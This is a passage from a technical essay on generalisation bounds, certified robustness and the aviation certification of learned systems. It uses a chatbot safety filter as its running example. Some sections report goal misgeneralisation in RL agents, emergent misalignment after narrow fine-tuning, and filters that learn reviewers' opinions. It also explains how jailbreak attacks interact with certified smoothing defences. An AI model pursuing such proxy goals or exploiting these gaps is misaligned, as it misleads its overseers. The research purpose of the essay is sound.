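Theorists have proposed many variants of these bounds but have rarely calculated them. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) lists 25 bounds, none of which was computed in full in the paper that introduced it. Most contain λ or a similar term that requires labels from the new distribution. Many also require a search over all the networks in a class, which is infeasible.

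Breitholtz and Johansson tested four bounds under favourable conditions. One task mixed ordinary handwritten digits with digits blended into patches of photographs, in different proportions for the old and new data. The other mixed chest X-rays from two collections. In both tasks the correct labels stayed the same, every kind of new image also occurred in the old data, and the largest density ratio was about 11. They also assumed they knew every image's density ratio exactly.

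All four bounds were vacuous on both tasks until the researchers used priors learned from part of the data, which made some of them meaningful. The best bound that needed no new labels weights each mistake on old data by the image's density ratio. A mistake can therefore count up to 11 times, and the complexity penalty is also multiplied by 11. For Dziugaite and Roy's digit network, whose divergence from its prior was 5,144 nats, the penalty in this formula is at least 19 percentage points before that multiplication and more than 200 after it. A prior learned from the data keeps the divergence small enough for the multiplied penalty to be tolerable.

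A company that knew the density ratios could apply the same weights to a test set. With 50,000 fresh labelled messages from the old stream and a largest ratio of 11, the weighting raises the allowance from 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points. But a plain test-set bound gives the same 7.5-point allowance with about 413 labelled messages from the new stream, and it doesn't require the density ratios.

### Letting the filter refuse

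The impossibility results assume that the filter must answer every message. Goldwasser and colleagues let it refuse, for instance by passing a message to a human reviewer. Their method needs labelled old messages and unlabelled new ones, and it guarantees that the filter answers few new messages wrongly. Since a filter could achieve this by refusing everything, the method also guarantees that the filter refuses few messages from the old distribution. The method can't guarantee few refusals on new messages, because these may be completely unfamiliar.

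The algorithm, called Rejectron, first trains a filter in the usual way. It then searches the class for a rival, meaning a classifier that agrees with the filter on the training messages but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. If it finds one, the filter refuses every message on which the two disagree, and the search continues among the rest. The search stops when no rivals are left. If the class contains a perfect classifier, the filter can't then be wrong on many of the remaining messages. The perfect classifier agrees with the filter on the training data, so it would otherwise be a rival, and the search would have found it.

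This works even if an attacker knows the filter and chooses the new messages to defeat it. In one experiment on handwritten letters, the researchers filled part of the test set with repeated copies of images that the classifier got wrong, much like the users who swap letters for digits. In another, they trained on lower-case letters and tested on a mix that included capitals. The simplest version of a related algorithm was highly accurate on the images it classified, and most of the images it rejected were adversarial or capital letters.

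The guarantee still requires a VC dimension far below the number of examples. With 10,000 messages of each kind, the theorem guarantees only that the linear filter, whose VC dimension is 21, wrongly answers at most 83% of new messages and refuses at most 41% of old ones. With a million messages of each kind, these limits fall to 10% and 5%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this slow √(D/n) rate of improvement is unavoidable for some classes.

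If the class can fit any labels, Rejectron can find a second classifier that agrees with the filter on every training message and disagrees with it on all the new ones. The filter then has to refuse to classify almost every message it hasn't seen before, even if the distribution of messages hasn't changed. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using the method where refusals would affect some groups of people more than others, such as people whose faces are missing from the training images.

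### Checking the new inputs first

Rejectron also assumes that a program can always find the classifier with the fewest mistakes, but finding it is computationally infeasible even for some very simple classes. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) looked for methods that run in reasonable time. Their learner inspects a batch of unlabelled new inputs and either accepts or rejects the whole batch. If it accepts, its classifier has low error on the new distribution, with high probability. It must also accept, with high probability, if the distribution hasn't changed.

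The main method compares the averages of products of features, such as feature 3 times feature 7, on old and new inputs. If the averages match for all products of up to k features, any polynomial of low enough degree has about the same average on both distributions. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if one approximates the other well on the old inputs, it also does so on the new ones. The method works for classes in which each function fits closely between two low-degree polynomials, one above and one below. It needs no assumptions about the new inputs, but the training inputs must follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian.

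*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the whole-batch check to some neural networks, with squared error as the loss. For several classes, *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gave much faster algorithms for refusing single inputs. The table gives example running times from all three papers, where d is the number of features and ε is the permitted extra error. The times for refusing single inputs treat the error and refusal rates as fixed.

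| Class | Training inputs | What the learner can refuse | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers through the origin | Log-concave (a family that includes Gaussians) | The whole batch | Polynomial in d/ε |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniformly random bits | The whole batch | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Functions of a fixed number of linear classifiers | Log-concave | Single inputs | Polynomial in d |
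| "Or" combinations of "and" rules, total size s | Uniformly random bits | Single inputs | d^O(log² s) |
| Networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units | Bounded | The whole batch | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Networks of depth t with k units in the first hidden layer | Bounded | The whole batch | Polynomial in d, times 2 to a power of about k√k × 2^(t−1)/ε |

None of these results covers the deep networks in current use. The last row formally includes deep ReLU networks, but even for a single hidden layer of 512 units and an error of 0.1, the exponent of 2 is about 230,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The method also trains by fitting polynomials with a kernel, so its guarantee applies to the resulting polynomial, not to a network trained by gradient descent.

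A better algorithm can't remove the need for the assumption about the training inputs unless it also efficiently solves a problem about learning logical formulas that theorists have long tried to solve efficiently. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. They also proved that, without the assumption, rejecting whole batches is computationally as hard as refusing single inputs. Both tasks are hard even for linear classifiers with a margin, where support vector machines do so well when the inputs don't change. The difficulty disappears for linear classifiers if the learner can choose inputs and ask for their labels before it sees the new batch.

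Conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a stated rate, also depends on assumptions about the inputs. Its standard form assumes that old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The usual extension to changed inputs assumes that the labelling rule stays the same and that the user knows the density ratios.

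### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Two filters that each get 0.1% of old messages wrong can disagree on at most 0.2% of them, but they may disagree on every message of a kind that the old stream lacked. The old data can't show which filter is right about those messages, and a bound calculated from the old data is the same for both.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this happens in practice. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Such models could behave very differently in use. They found examples in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing, genomics and predictions from health records. Choosing the model with the best test score doesn't solve the problem, because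 the scores are the same.

For systems that act, the undetermined part may be the system's goal. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that its designers didn't intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recounts a well-known 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes two similar results. Agents that had always found cheese in the upper-right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained with twice as many chests as keys still collected every key when the ratio was reversed, although half the keys were then useless.

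During training, "get the coin" and "go to the end of the level" earned the same reward. A generalisation bound on the agent's failure rate could have been tight and correct for levels like those in training, and it would have been the same whichever goal the agent had learned.

Later experiments tested how changes in training affect the outcome. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used some levels on which the intended goal and a simpler substitute lead to the same behaviour, and others on which they conflict. In the two cheese environments, every training method scored highly on levels where the goals agree. On levels where they conflict, some agents competently pursued the substitute, although nobody had ever rewarded them for it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared over 100 ways of training an agent in successive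 stages and tested each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. The paper aims to predict how an agent will behave there from how it was trained, which a bound based only on training performance can't do.

Language models can also change in ways that don't show up on their training task. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises experiments in which further training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, made a model misbehave on many unrelated subjects. Further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the data is harmless. The bounds that Zhu and colleagues calculated for small adapters each cover only problems like those in the adapter's training data. A company could have an excellent bound on a model's accuracy in mathematics and still not know how the same training had affected its answers to requests for weapons.

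Correct labels don't guarantee correct behaviour on new kinds of input either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that learns from labels that are always right. The agent may learn to give the correct label or the label a human engineer would give, and both are optimal on the training data. They differ on inputs designed to fool the engineer. Even if the company's reviewers labelled all 50,000 messages correctly, the filter may have learned to predict the reviewers' opinion. This would become visible only when someone sent a dangerous request that the reviewers would have mistaken for harmless.

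## Can a margin certify single decisions?

A bound on the error rate fails if more users start replacing letters with digits. A margin can support a guarantee that doesn't depend on how often each kind of message arrives. If the scores change slowly as the input changes, a message that scores much higher for "dangerous" than for "harmless" can't be classified as "harmless" unless it changes a lot.

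### From a lead to a radius

In this section the margin m is the lead of the highest score over the second highest. Suppose the network's Lipschitz constant is at most L, and the input moves a distance d. Then

length of the change in the scores ≤ L × d,

fall in the lead ≤ √2 × length of the change in the scores ≤ √2 × L × d.

The √2 appears because the lead is a difference between two scores, which falls fastest when one score drops and the other rises by the same amount. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) shows that no change smaller than m/(√2 × L) can therefore alter the decision. With m = 2 and L = 4, the certified radius is 2/5.66, or about 0.35. If an image's pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, a change of that length could move one value by about 90 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale, or a thousand values by about 3 steps each.

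The proof doesn't involve the training data, so it needs no i.i.d. assumption and has no term for VC dimension or the number of parameters. It holds even for a network that has memorised random labels. Doubling the last layer's weights changes neither the radius nor the normalised margins in generalisation bounds.

The hard part is finding a good value for L. The product of the layers' spectral norms is a valid but loose limit. For a network trained in the usual way, Tsuzuku and Sato's group found that their limit was about 40 times the steepest slope they could measure. The certified radius was about 1/80 the size of the smallest change they found that fooled the network.

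A large lead doesn't help if the Lipschitz constant L is unknown. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), an ordinary image network has a lead of 10.2 on one CIFAR10 photograph but loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a small Lipschitz constant has a certified radius of 0.24 around a CIFAR10 photograph.

### Building the network around L

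If every layer has a spectral norm of at most 1, the product of these norms is also at most 1, and so is L. Designers achieve this with orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them. They can penalise departures from orthogonality during training, but this makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal. To keep them exactly orthogonal, designers can compute the weights from free parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, or use an update rule that moves only among orthogonal matrices.

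Such a network always comes with certificates, but their radii may be close to zero unless training also rewards large margins. Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2 × c × L to every score except the correct one during training, so the correct score has to exceed the others by enough to certify a radius of c. If c is too large, the best solution is a network that gives every input the same answer.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier systems had at most 32 million. Their network combines information from different parts of an image by shifting it sideways, up and down instead of using attention, because the attention in Transformers has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no Transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

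### Smoothing with noise

Randomised smoothing certifies a new classifier built from an existing network. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the network's most frequent answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that with two classes the answer can't change within a radius of

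σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the probability of the winning answer on a noisy copy and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard Gaussian lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the radius is 1.16.

Moving the input moves the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the vote can't change abruptly. The worst case is a network with a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and even there the winning class keeps its majority up to the stated radius. Without further knowledge of the network, no larger radius can be guaranteed. The result also amounts to a Lipschitz certificate, because Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any network.

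Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. This is a test-set bound with the copies as fresh examples, which are independent because the certifier generates the noise. If 10,000 copies all get the same answer, p is at least 99.93% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. Ten times as many copies would raise the radius only to 3.8σ. More noise also increases the radius, but makes the input harder to classify.

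Hu and colleagues object that smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image and leaves a small chance, usually below 0.1%, of a false certificate. But smoothing works with networks of any size or design. Newer versions remove the noise with a second model before classifying the image, so they can use existing classifiers. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) combines a denoiser of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 87 million.

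*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher certified accuracies with nearly a tenth of the computation. However, its method passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network around each input, so the reported accuracies are only as reliable as that approximation.

### Proving it case by case

Formal verification tries to prove that no change from a permitted set alters a network's decision on a given input. Usually each pixel value may change by up to ε. The leading tools work through the network layer by layer, calculating limits on what each unit can output. A ReLU that could be either on or off gets straight-line limits that cover both cases. If the correct class still leads in the worst case, the proof is complete. Otherwise the tool splits the problem in two, with one ReLU on in one half and off in the other, and tries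 again. The number of cases can double with each split, and the general problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in every case.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report 60,000 such problems on six image networks trained to make verification easier. The winning tool left 2,994 of them undecided after 1,000 seconds each. For one network with wider layers, 14% of the problems timed out. That network was more accurate than its narrower counterpart (85.4% against 83.5%), but its certified accuracy was lower (60.3% against 66.0%).

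The competition also included an image network with 138 million parameters and two vision Transformers cut down to two or three layers. Verifiers can have bugs. The winner gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the fourth-placed tool gave 94 such answers.

When a network has only a few inputs, a verifier can cover every situation the network might meet, as Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) did in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

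### What accuracy remains

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate at the stated size of change. The table gives results in per cent. TinyImageNet is a dataset of small images in 200 classes.

| Method | Dataset | Change covered | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Lipschitz constant (Hu and colleagues) | CIFAR10 | Distance 0.14 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
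| | CIFAR10 | Distance 0.42 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| | CIFAR100 | Distance 0.14 | 63.6 | 55.2 |
| | ImageNet | Distance 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| | ImageNet | Distance 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | ImageNet | Distance 1 | 57 | 37 |
| Verification (Ladner and colleagues) | CIFAR10 | Every value by 2/255 | 83.5 | 66.0 |
| | CIFAR10 | Every value by 8/255 | 57.2 | 35.5 |
| | TinyImageNet | Every value by 1/255 | 41.9 | 28.4 |

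Certification greatly reduces accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) starts from an ImageNet classifier that is 88.6% accurate without certificates, compared with 57.0% for the best Lipschitz network in the table. At a distance of 1, the 2019 smoothed classifier, whose certificates are probabilistic, still has higher certified accuracy than the two-billion-parameter network from 2026.

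The certified changes are also very small. Brightening a CIFAR10 image by one per cent of the full range changes each of its 3,072 values by 0.01, which moves the image a distance of 0.55. This is more than the largest CIFAR10 radius in the Lipschitz rows, so the certificate doesn't cover the brighter image, although the network may well classify it correctly.

### Certificates for text

Words can't change by small numerical amounts, so certificates for text need another measure of distance. Brau and colleagues describe a method that counts the characters or tokens inserted, deleted or replaced. In one run of the network, it certifies that the decision will stay the same up to a certain number of these edits. For the company's filter, the certificate could cover letters replaced with digits, up to that number.

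*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for larger language models that makes many copies of the user's message, randomly removes parts of each, and combines the results. Suppose each copy keeps 10 words of a 100-word message. An attacker who changes three words affects only the copies that keep at least one of them, about 27% of the total. If more than about 77% of copies of the original message lead to a refusal, the attacker can't overturn the majority. But an attacker who rewrites 30 words affects 98% of the copies, and no majority is large enough to guarantee a refusal. In tests on Llama-3, the method cut the success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this rate was measured on known attacks and is not certified.

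Some certificates depend on assumptions about the attacker. SmoothLLM randomly alters characters in a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds, because the attack's success rate declines gradually as more characters change. It instead assumes that attacks fail with at least a given probability, but this probability is estimated from known attacks, so the assumption may not hold for a new kind of attack.

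Verifiers can also check small classifiers that take a language model's output as their input. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden units uses 30 of them. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the smallest box that contains a set of paraphrases. The proof doesn't cover paraphrases outside the box. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applies a similar check to classifiers that guard chatbots, testing whether the classifier's score stays above the flagging threshold throughout a region that represents some harmful behaviour.

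### Stable is not the same as correct

A certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If the filter passes a weapon request by a wide margin, the certificate guarantees that it will also pass every variation within the certified radius. A filter that gives every message the same passing score never flags anything, yet its Lipschitz constant is zero and its certified radius is infinite around every message.

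The radius is still useful while the filter is running, because the company can calculate it without a label. The company could send a reviewer any message with a small radius. When the radius is large, an attacker who started from a nearby message has gained nothing, because the filter would have given the original the same answer.

This relies on the program calculating the radius correctly. A common method for finding a layer's spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. If L is 4 but the program returns 3.2, the radius in the earlier example becomes 0.44 instead of 0.35. Brau and colleagues describe a case in which flaws in a certifier let a model pass as robust on 98.42% of handwritten-digit test images at a radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on more than 1.58% of the images, so some of the images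 certified as robust were not.

### Robustness on inputs not yet seen

A certificate applies to an input we already have. How often future inputs will get a correct and stable answer is again a question for learning theory. The robust risk is the probability that the classifier misclassifies a new input or at least one permitted variation of it.

Robust error tends to generalise worse than ordinary error. When Hu and colleagues enlarged their CIFAR10 network from 64 million to 256 million parameters, its accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but its certified accuracy at a distance of 0.42 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. They attribute such declines to the dataset's small size, and adding artificially generated images raised both figures.

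If a class has finite VC dimension, a learner can succeed on ordinary risk by picking the classifier in the class with the fewest training mistakes. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) found in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this approach can fail for robust risk, even when the VC dimension is 1.

Montasser's group start with 3n inputs, far apart and all labelled +1. Each classifier is right everywhere except at n weak spots, each close to a different input. No two classifiers share a weak spot, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. Only 2n of the inputs occur in use, and one classifier has no weak spot near any of them. A learner that sees n examples can avoid classifiers with weak spots near the inputs it has seen, but it can't tell which of the others will occur. On average, about half the weak spots of the classifier it picks will be near inputs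 that occur, which gives a robust risk of about 25%. The group then combine these constructions for every n into a single class for which no amount of data is enough.

The learner can avoid this problem by outputting a classifier that isn't in the class. In this construction, a majority vote of any three classifiers is right everywhere, because at most one of them is wrong at any point. Montasser and colleagues proved that majority votes are enough for every class with a finite VC dimension and every set of permitted changes. Their proof, like the bound that counts support vectors, relies on rebuilding the learner's output from a small part of the training data.

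The amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, although for linear classifiers it grows only roughly as the square of that dimension. Linear classifiers also need a minimum amount of data proportional to the fat-shattering dimension at a scale equal to the permitted distance. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for an overparameterised network whose VC dimension exceeds the number of training examples.

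A test-set bound also works for robust risk, because a fixed network either has a correct, certified answer for a test input or does not. The best network in the table had correct, certified answers for 81.7% of 10,000 CIFAR10 test images at a distance of 0.14. If those images played no part in its design, the rate for new images from the same source is at least 80.2%, with 99% confidence. This rate is an average that again depends on the i.i.d. assumption, and an attacker can choose to start from an image without a certificate.

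## Has any learned system been certified with such a bound?

There seems to be no published case of a regulator approving a learned system based on a VC or margin bound. Civil aviation has come closest to requiring such a bound. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft for the EU, tells companies that want approval for a machine-learning system to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds".

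Aviation doesn't certify ordinary software with such a bound. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, explain that engineers set a tolerable failure rate for each function, such as one failure per billion hours for flight control. Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't confirm a rate that low. Developers instead follow the DO-178 standard, under which they trace every requirement through design, code and tests. A trained network doesn't fit this scheme, because nobody can point to the weights that carry out a given requirement.

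Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which learned systems, including one that reads runway signs, proved compatible with conventional methods up to level C. Above that level, according to the paper, developers need methods designed for AI.

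### How the request arose

EASA first studied the problem with Daedalean, a Zurich autopilot start-up. Their ten-month project produced the report *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* in March 2020. EASA called it a first major step in defining "learning assurance", which adapts aviation's development standards to trained models. Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and testing on the way up. The report turned the V into a W by adding steps for preparing data, training a network and verifying the result.

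A second project with Daedalean studied a camera system that detects other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) attaches several conditions to any guarantee about unseen data. Inputs in flight must fit the distribution that developers identified beforehand, so the system needs a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs. The guarantee must still hold when the network runs on the aircraft's hardware, for which engineers may have simplified it. Developers who evaluate several models on the test set must also control those evaluations carefully, or they invalidate the guarantee.

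Neither project approved a product, and a disclaimer in the second report rules out any expectation of future certification.

### The formula in the guidance

EASA asks for bounds in Objective LM-04 of its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024). The paper covers systems that assist people or act under their oversight, and it is guidance for applicants until EASA adopts formal rules.

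EASA suggests statistical learning theory as a way to meet the objective. It cites Vapnik and Chervonenkis and gives the VC bound in this form, where D is the VC dimension and n the number of training examples:

gap < √( (D ln(2n/D) + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

EASA's version is the formula Burges quotes, with two constants missing. The omission makes little difference for the company's linear filter, with D = 21 and 10,000 messages, where EASA's version gives an allowance of 12 percentage points and Burges's gives 13. It matters a great deal for a large network, because as D grows, the allowance in EASA's version rises to about 86 points, when D is roughly three-quarters of n, and then falls. With 50,000 training images and a VC dimension of 100,000, EASA's version gives an allowance of 1 point, while Burges's gives more than 100. For the small Inception network, if its VC dimension equals its number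 of parameters, EASA's version requires the square root of a negative number. An applicant who used EASA's version without checking that D was far below n could present a vacuous bound as an excellent one.

EASA doesn't recommend the formula for such networks. Citing the 2020 report, it concludes that bounds for large models are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data". It mentions compression as a way to get stronger bounds and allows that applicants may have sharper ones in the foreseeable future. In the meantime, it points to bounds from the testing phase, which don't depend on the model's complexity, but it notes that the applicant needs a large test set as well as the training data.

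EASA uses VC theory to introduce one of its objectives, but an applicant can meet that objective with a test-set bound, which does not depend on VC dimension.

### What surrounds the bound

Under a later objective, LM-14, applicants are to verify the anticipated bound on test data. This is a sensible check on the calculation, but a useless bound can also pass it. A bound of 118% on the error rate always passes, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. If the bound was itself computed from the test set, checking it against the same data adds nothing, and the applicant would need a second test set.

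The final test results go into the system's safety assessment, where engineers have to decide whether the error rate is tolerable. EASA sets no general figure for the size of the bound.

Some of the other objectives address the assumptions behind a test-set bound. The test data must share no examples with the training or validation data. If the developers change the network after poor test results, they may need a new test set. EASA also doesn't currently accept systems that keep learning in operation, which helps because a test-set bound covers one fixed model.

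Applicants must also show that their data are representative of the conditions the system was designed for. Further tests cover snow and fog, inputs from outside those conditions, and inputs chosen to cause mistakes. EASA considers formal verification promising for these tests, but currently limited to checking behaviour near particular inputs. Margin-based certificates would serve here as evidence of robustness, but would not satisfy LM-04.

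The advice on choosing a model follows the older textbook view that a family of models should be complex enough to fit the data but not so complex that the result varies greatly between training sets. Double descent shows that this variation can shrink again in very large models, so the advice could lead an applicant to reject a network that predicts well.

### One objective becomes two

EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for comment in June 2026, with replies due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. According to Christensen and colleagues, it splits LM-04 into one objective for before training and one for after.

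The first of these objectives is hard to meet with a large network. Margin bounds and most PAC-Bayes bounds depend on the trained weights, which don't exist before training. A bound that uses only the architecture, the training method and the number of examples can be computed before training, but the random-label experiment showed that any such bound must be close to vacuous for a network that can memorise its training set. Christensen and colleagues agree that learning-theory bounds are still too loose for large networks to meet this objective.

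An applicant could calculate two kinds of allowance before training starts. If the applicant commits to testing one finished network on 50,000 fresh images, a test-set bound gives an allowance of 0.7 points at 99% confidence. The other kind comes from restricting training to a small class, such as the adapters of Zhu and colleagues. With as many training problems as they had for mathematics, the finite-class allowance is about 8 points for any adapter that training might find. Whether EASA would accept either approach for the first objective depends on the final text.

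The rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 EASA responded to the EU's AI Act with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to each field of aviation. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards such requirements.

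In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) still presented both NPA 2025-07 and Issue 03 as proposals. The paper suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants, including how they verified that a model generalises, but none of the questions mentions a numerical bound.

### What EASA's own research project tried

EASA commissioned a two-year study of how applicants could meet its harder objectives. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports the results. The consortium (Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis) reviewed and classified generalisation bounds, and examined their limits as guarantees about unseen data.

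It lists misunderstanding these bounds as a common pitfall, because some norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalisation. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues had found this for the spectral bound. An applicant who chose the network with the smallest such bound could easily choose the worse one.

The consortium worked on three aviation tasks, and ordinary testing can confirm whether a system meets the targets for two of them. A system that transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions should get at most 10% of words wrong, and one that finds damage in photographs of aircraft should be 95% accurate. If the damage detector got 3% of 6,000 fresh photographs wrong, the test-set bound would put its risk just below 5% with 99% confidence, provided the photographs were independent and typical of those in use.

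In the third task, a network replaces the tables of a collision-avoidance system for drones and is meant to fit them completely. The tables contain the right answer for every listed situation, so this is a storage problem that engineers can solve without a generalisation bound.

### Checking every entry

Christensen and colleagues' Safety Nets do this for simplified versions of ACAS X, a new generation of collision-avoidance systems. ACAS X chooses its warnings from tables that engineers computed in advance. Even after heavy reduction, the tables need at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight computer may have only 512 megabytes. A neural network can replace the tables using far less memory, but it will get some entries wrong.

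A Safety Net keeps a list of those mistakes. Christensen and colleagues train networks on the whole table, then run each network on every entry and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the program looks for the current situation in the list and consults the network only if it isn't there. The combined system therefore agrees with the table on every entry, and a less accurate network only makes the list longer.

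The tests used two open-source systems by Julian and Kochenderfer, one that advises turning left or right and one that advises climbing or descending. The entry counts below are totals over all networks. A MiB is slightly more than a megabyte.

| | Turning | Climbing and descending |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
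| Corrections stored | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit on the flight computer. On a workstation, each took less than a tenth of a millisecond to produce an answer, and ACAS X needs only about one answer a second.

Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets LM-04 with a stronger claim than a statistical bound, because the generalisation gap is zero by construction. Under Issue 03, they claim to meet only the objective that applies after training. The argument uses no training sample, i.i.d. assumption or confidence level. For the entries in the table, its soundness depends on that of the program that checks them.

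These networks aren't overparameterised either. Each turning network has 21,105 parameters and 53,792 table entries to learn, and each climbing network has 41,809 parameters for about 4 million entries. VC theory would still be little help. If the VC dimension equalled the number of parameters, Burges's formula would give an allowance of 102 points for a turning network and 25 points for a climbing network. Strictly, the formula doesn't apply, because it assumes two classes and random samples, and the table meets neither condition.

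Real aircraft can be in situations that fall between those in the table. The turning system has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing, which are 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced. For a bearing between two of these, a Safety Net gives the answer for the nearer one, whereas the original system blended the scores of neighbouring entries. The two can therefore give different answers, and the proof doesn't cover those differences.

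Other researchers built an earlier version of the idea for drones, and it covered continuous regions. They divided the situations into 304,000 boxes, used formal verification to check the network's possible answers throughout each box, and added any box that failed to the list. But they did this only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time until the aircraft are closest. Christensen and colleagues leave for future work the task of extending their own guarantee from points to regions.

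They also warn that the two test systems are much smaller than the real ones. The turning system, for example, assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. They estimate that a grid covering the full range of conditions for the drone version of ACAS X would have about 1.2 billion entries per network, over 20,000 times as many as now. A Safety Net also reproduces any mistake in the table, such as recommending a turn that leads to a collision.

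The company that runs the chatbot can't use this approach because it has no table of correct answers and no list of messages to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^470 possible 100-word messages.

### Guarantees for robots in new surroundings

Robotics researchers have used generalisation bounds where listing every situation is impossible. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2021) treat each environment, such as a room with obstacles in particular places, as one training example. The model is the robot's controller, and the loss measures how badly the robot does there, such as 1 if it crashes and 0 if it doesn't. A PAC-Bayes bound then gives an upper limit on the average loss in new environments.

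They trained controllers to avoid obstacles and grasp objects in simulation, and also flew a small drone through obstacle courses. As with Dziugaite and Roy's digit networks, the bound applies to a controller drawn at random and does not use VC dimension or margin.

Successive images from a drone's camera are nearly identical, so they aren't independent examples. Counting each environment as one example avoids this problem, because separate rooms can be independent. But it leaves far fewer examples, since flights through a thousand rooms count as a thousand examples even if they produce millions of images. With 1,000 environments and 99% confidence, the PAC-Bayes formula given earlier has an allowance of at least 6.6 percentage points, even if training doesn't change the controller from the prior.

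The bound also holds only if the new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments. A bound for rooms with randomly placed pillars gives no assurance about a forest. If the training rooms were simulated, the bound applies to simulated flights, and applying it to a real drone requires a separate argument that the simulator is accurate enough. These results demonstrate a method on research robots, and no regulator was involved.

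### A statistical certificate for regulators

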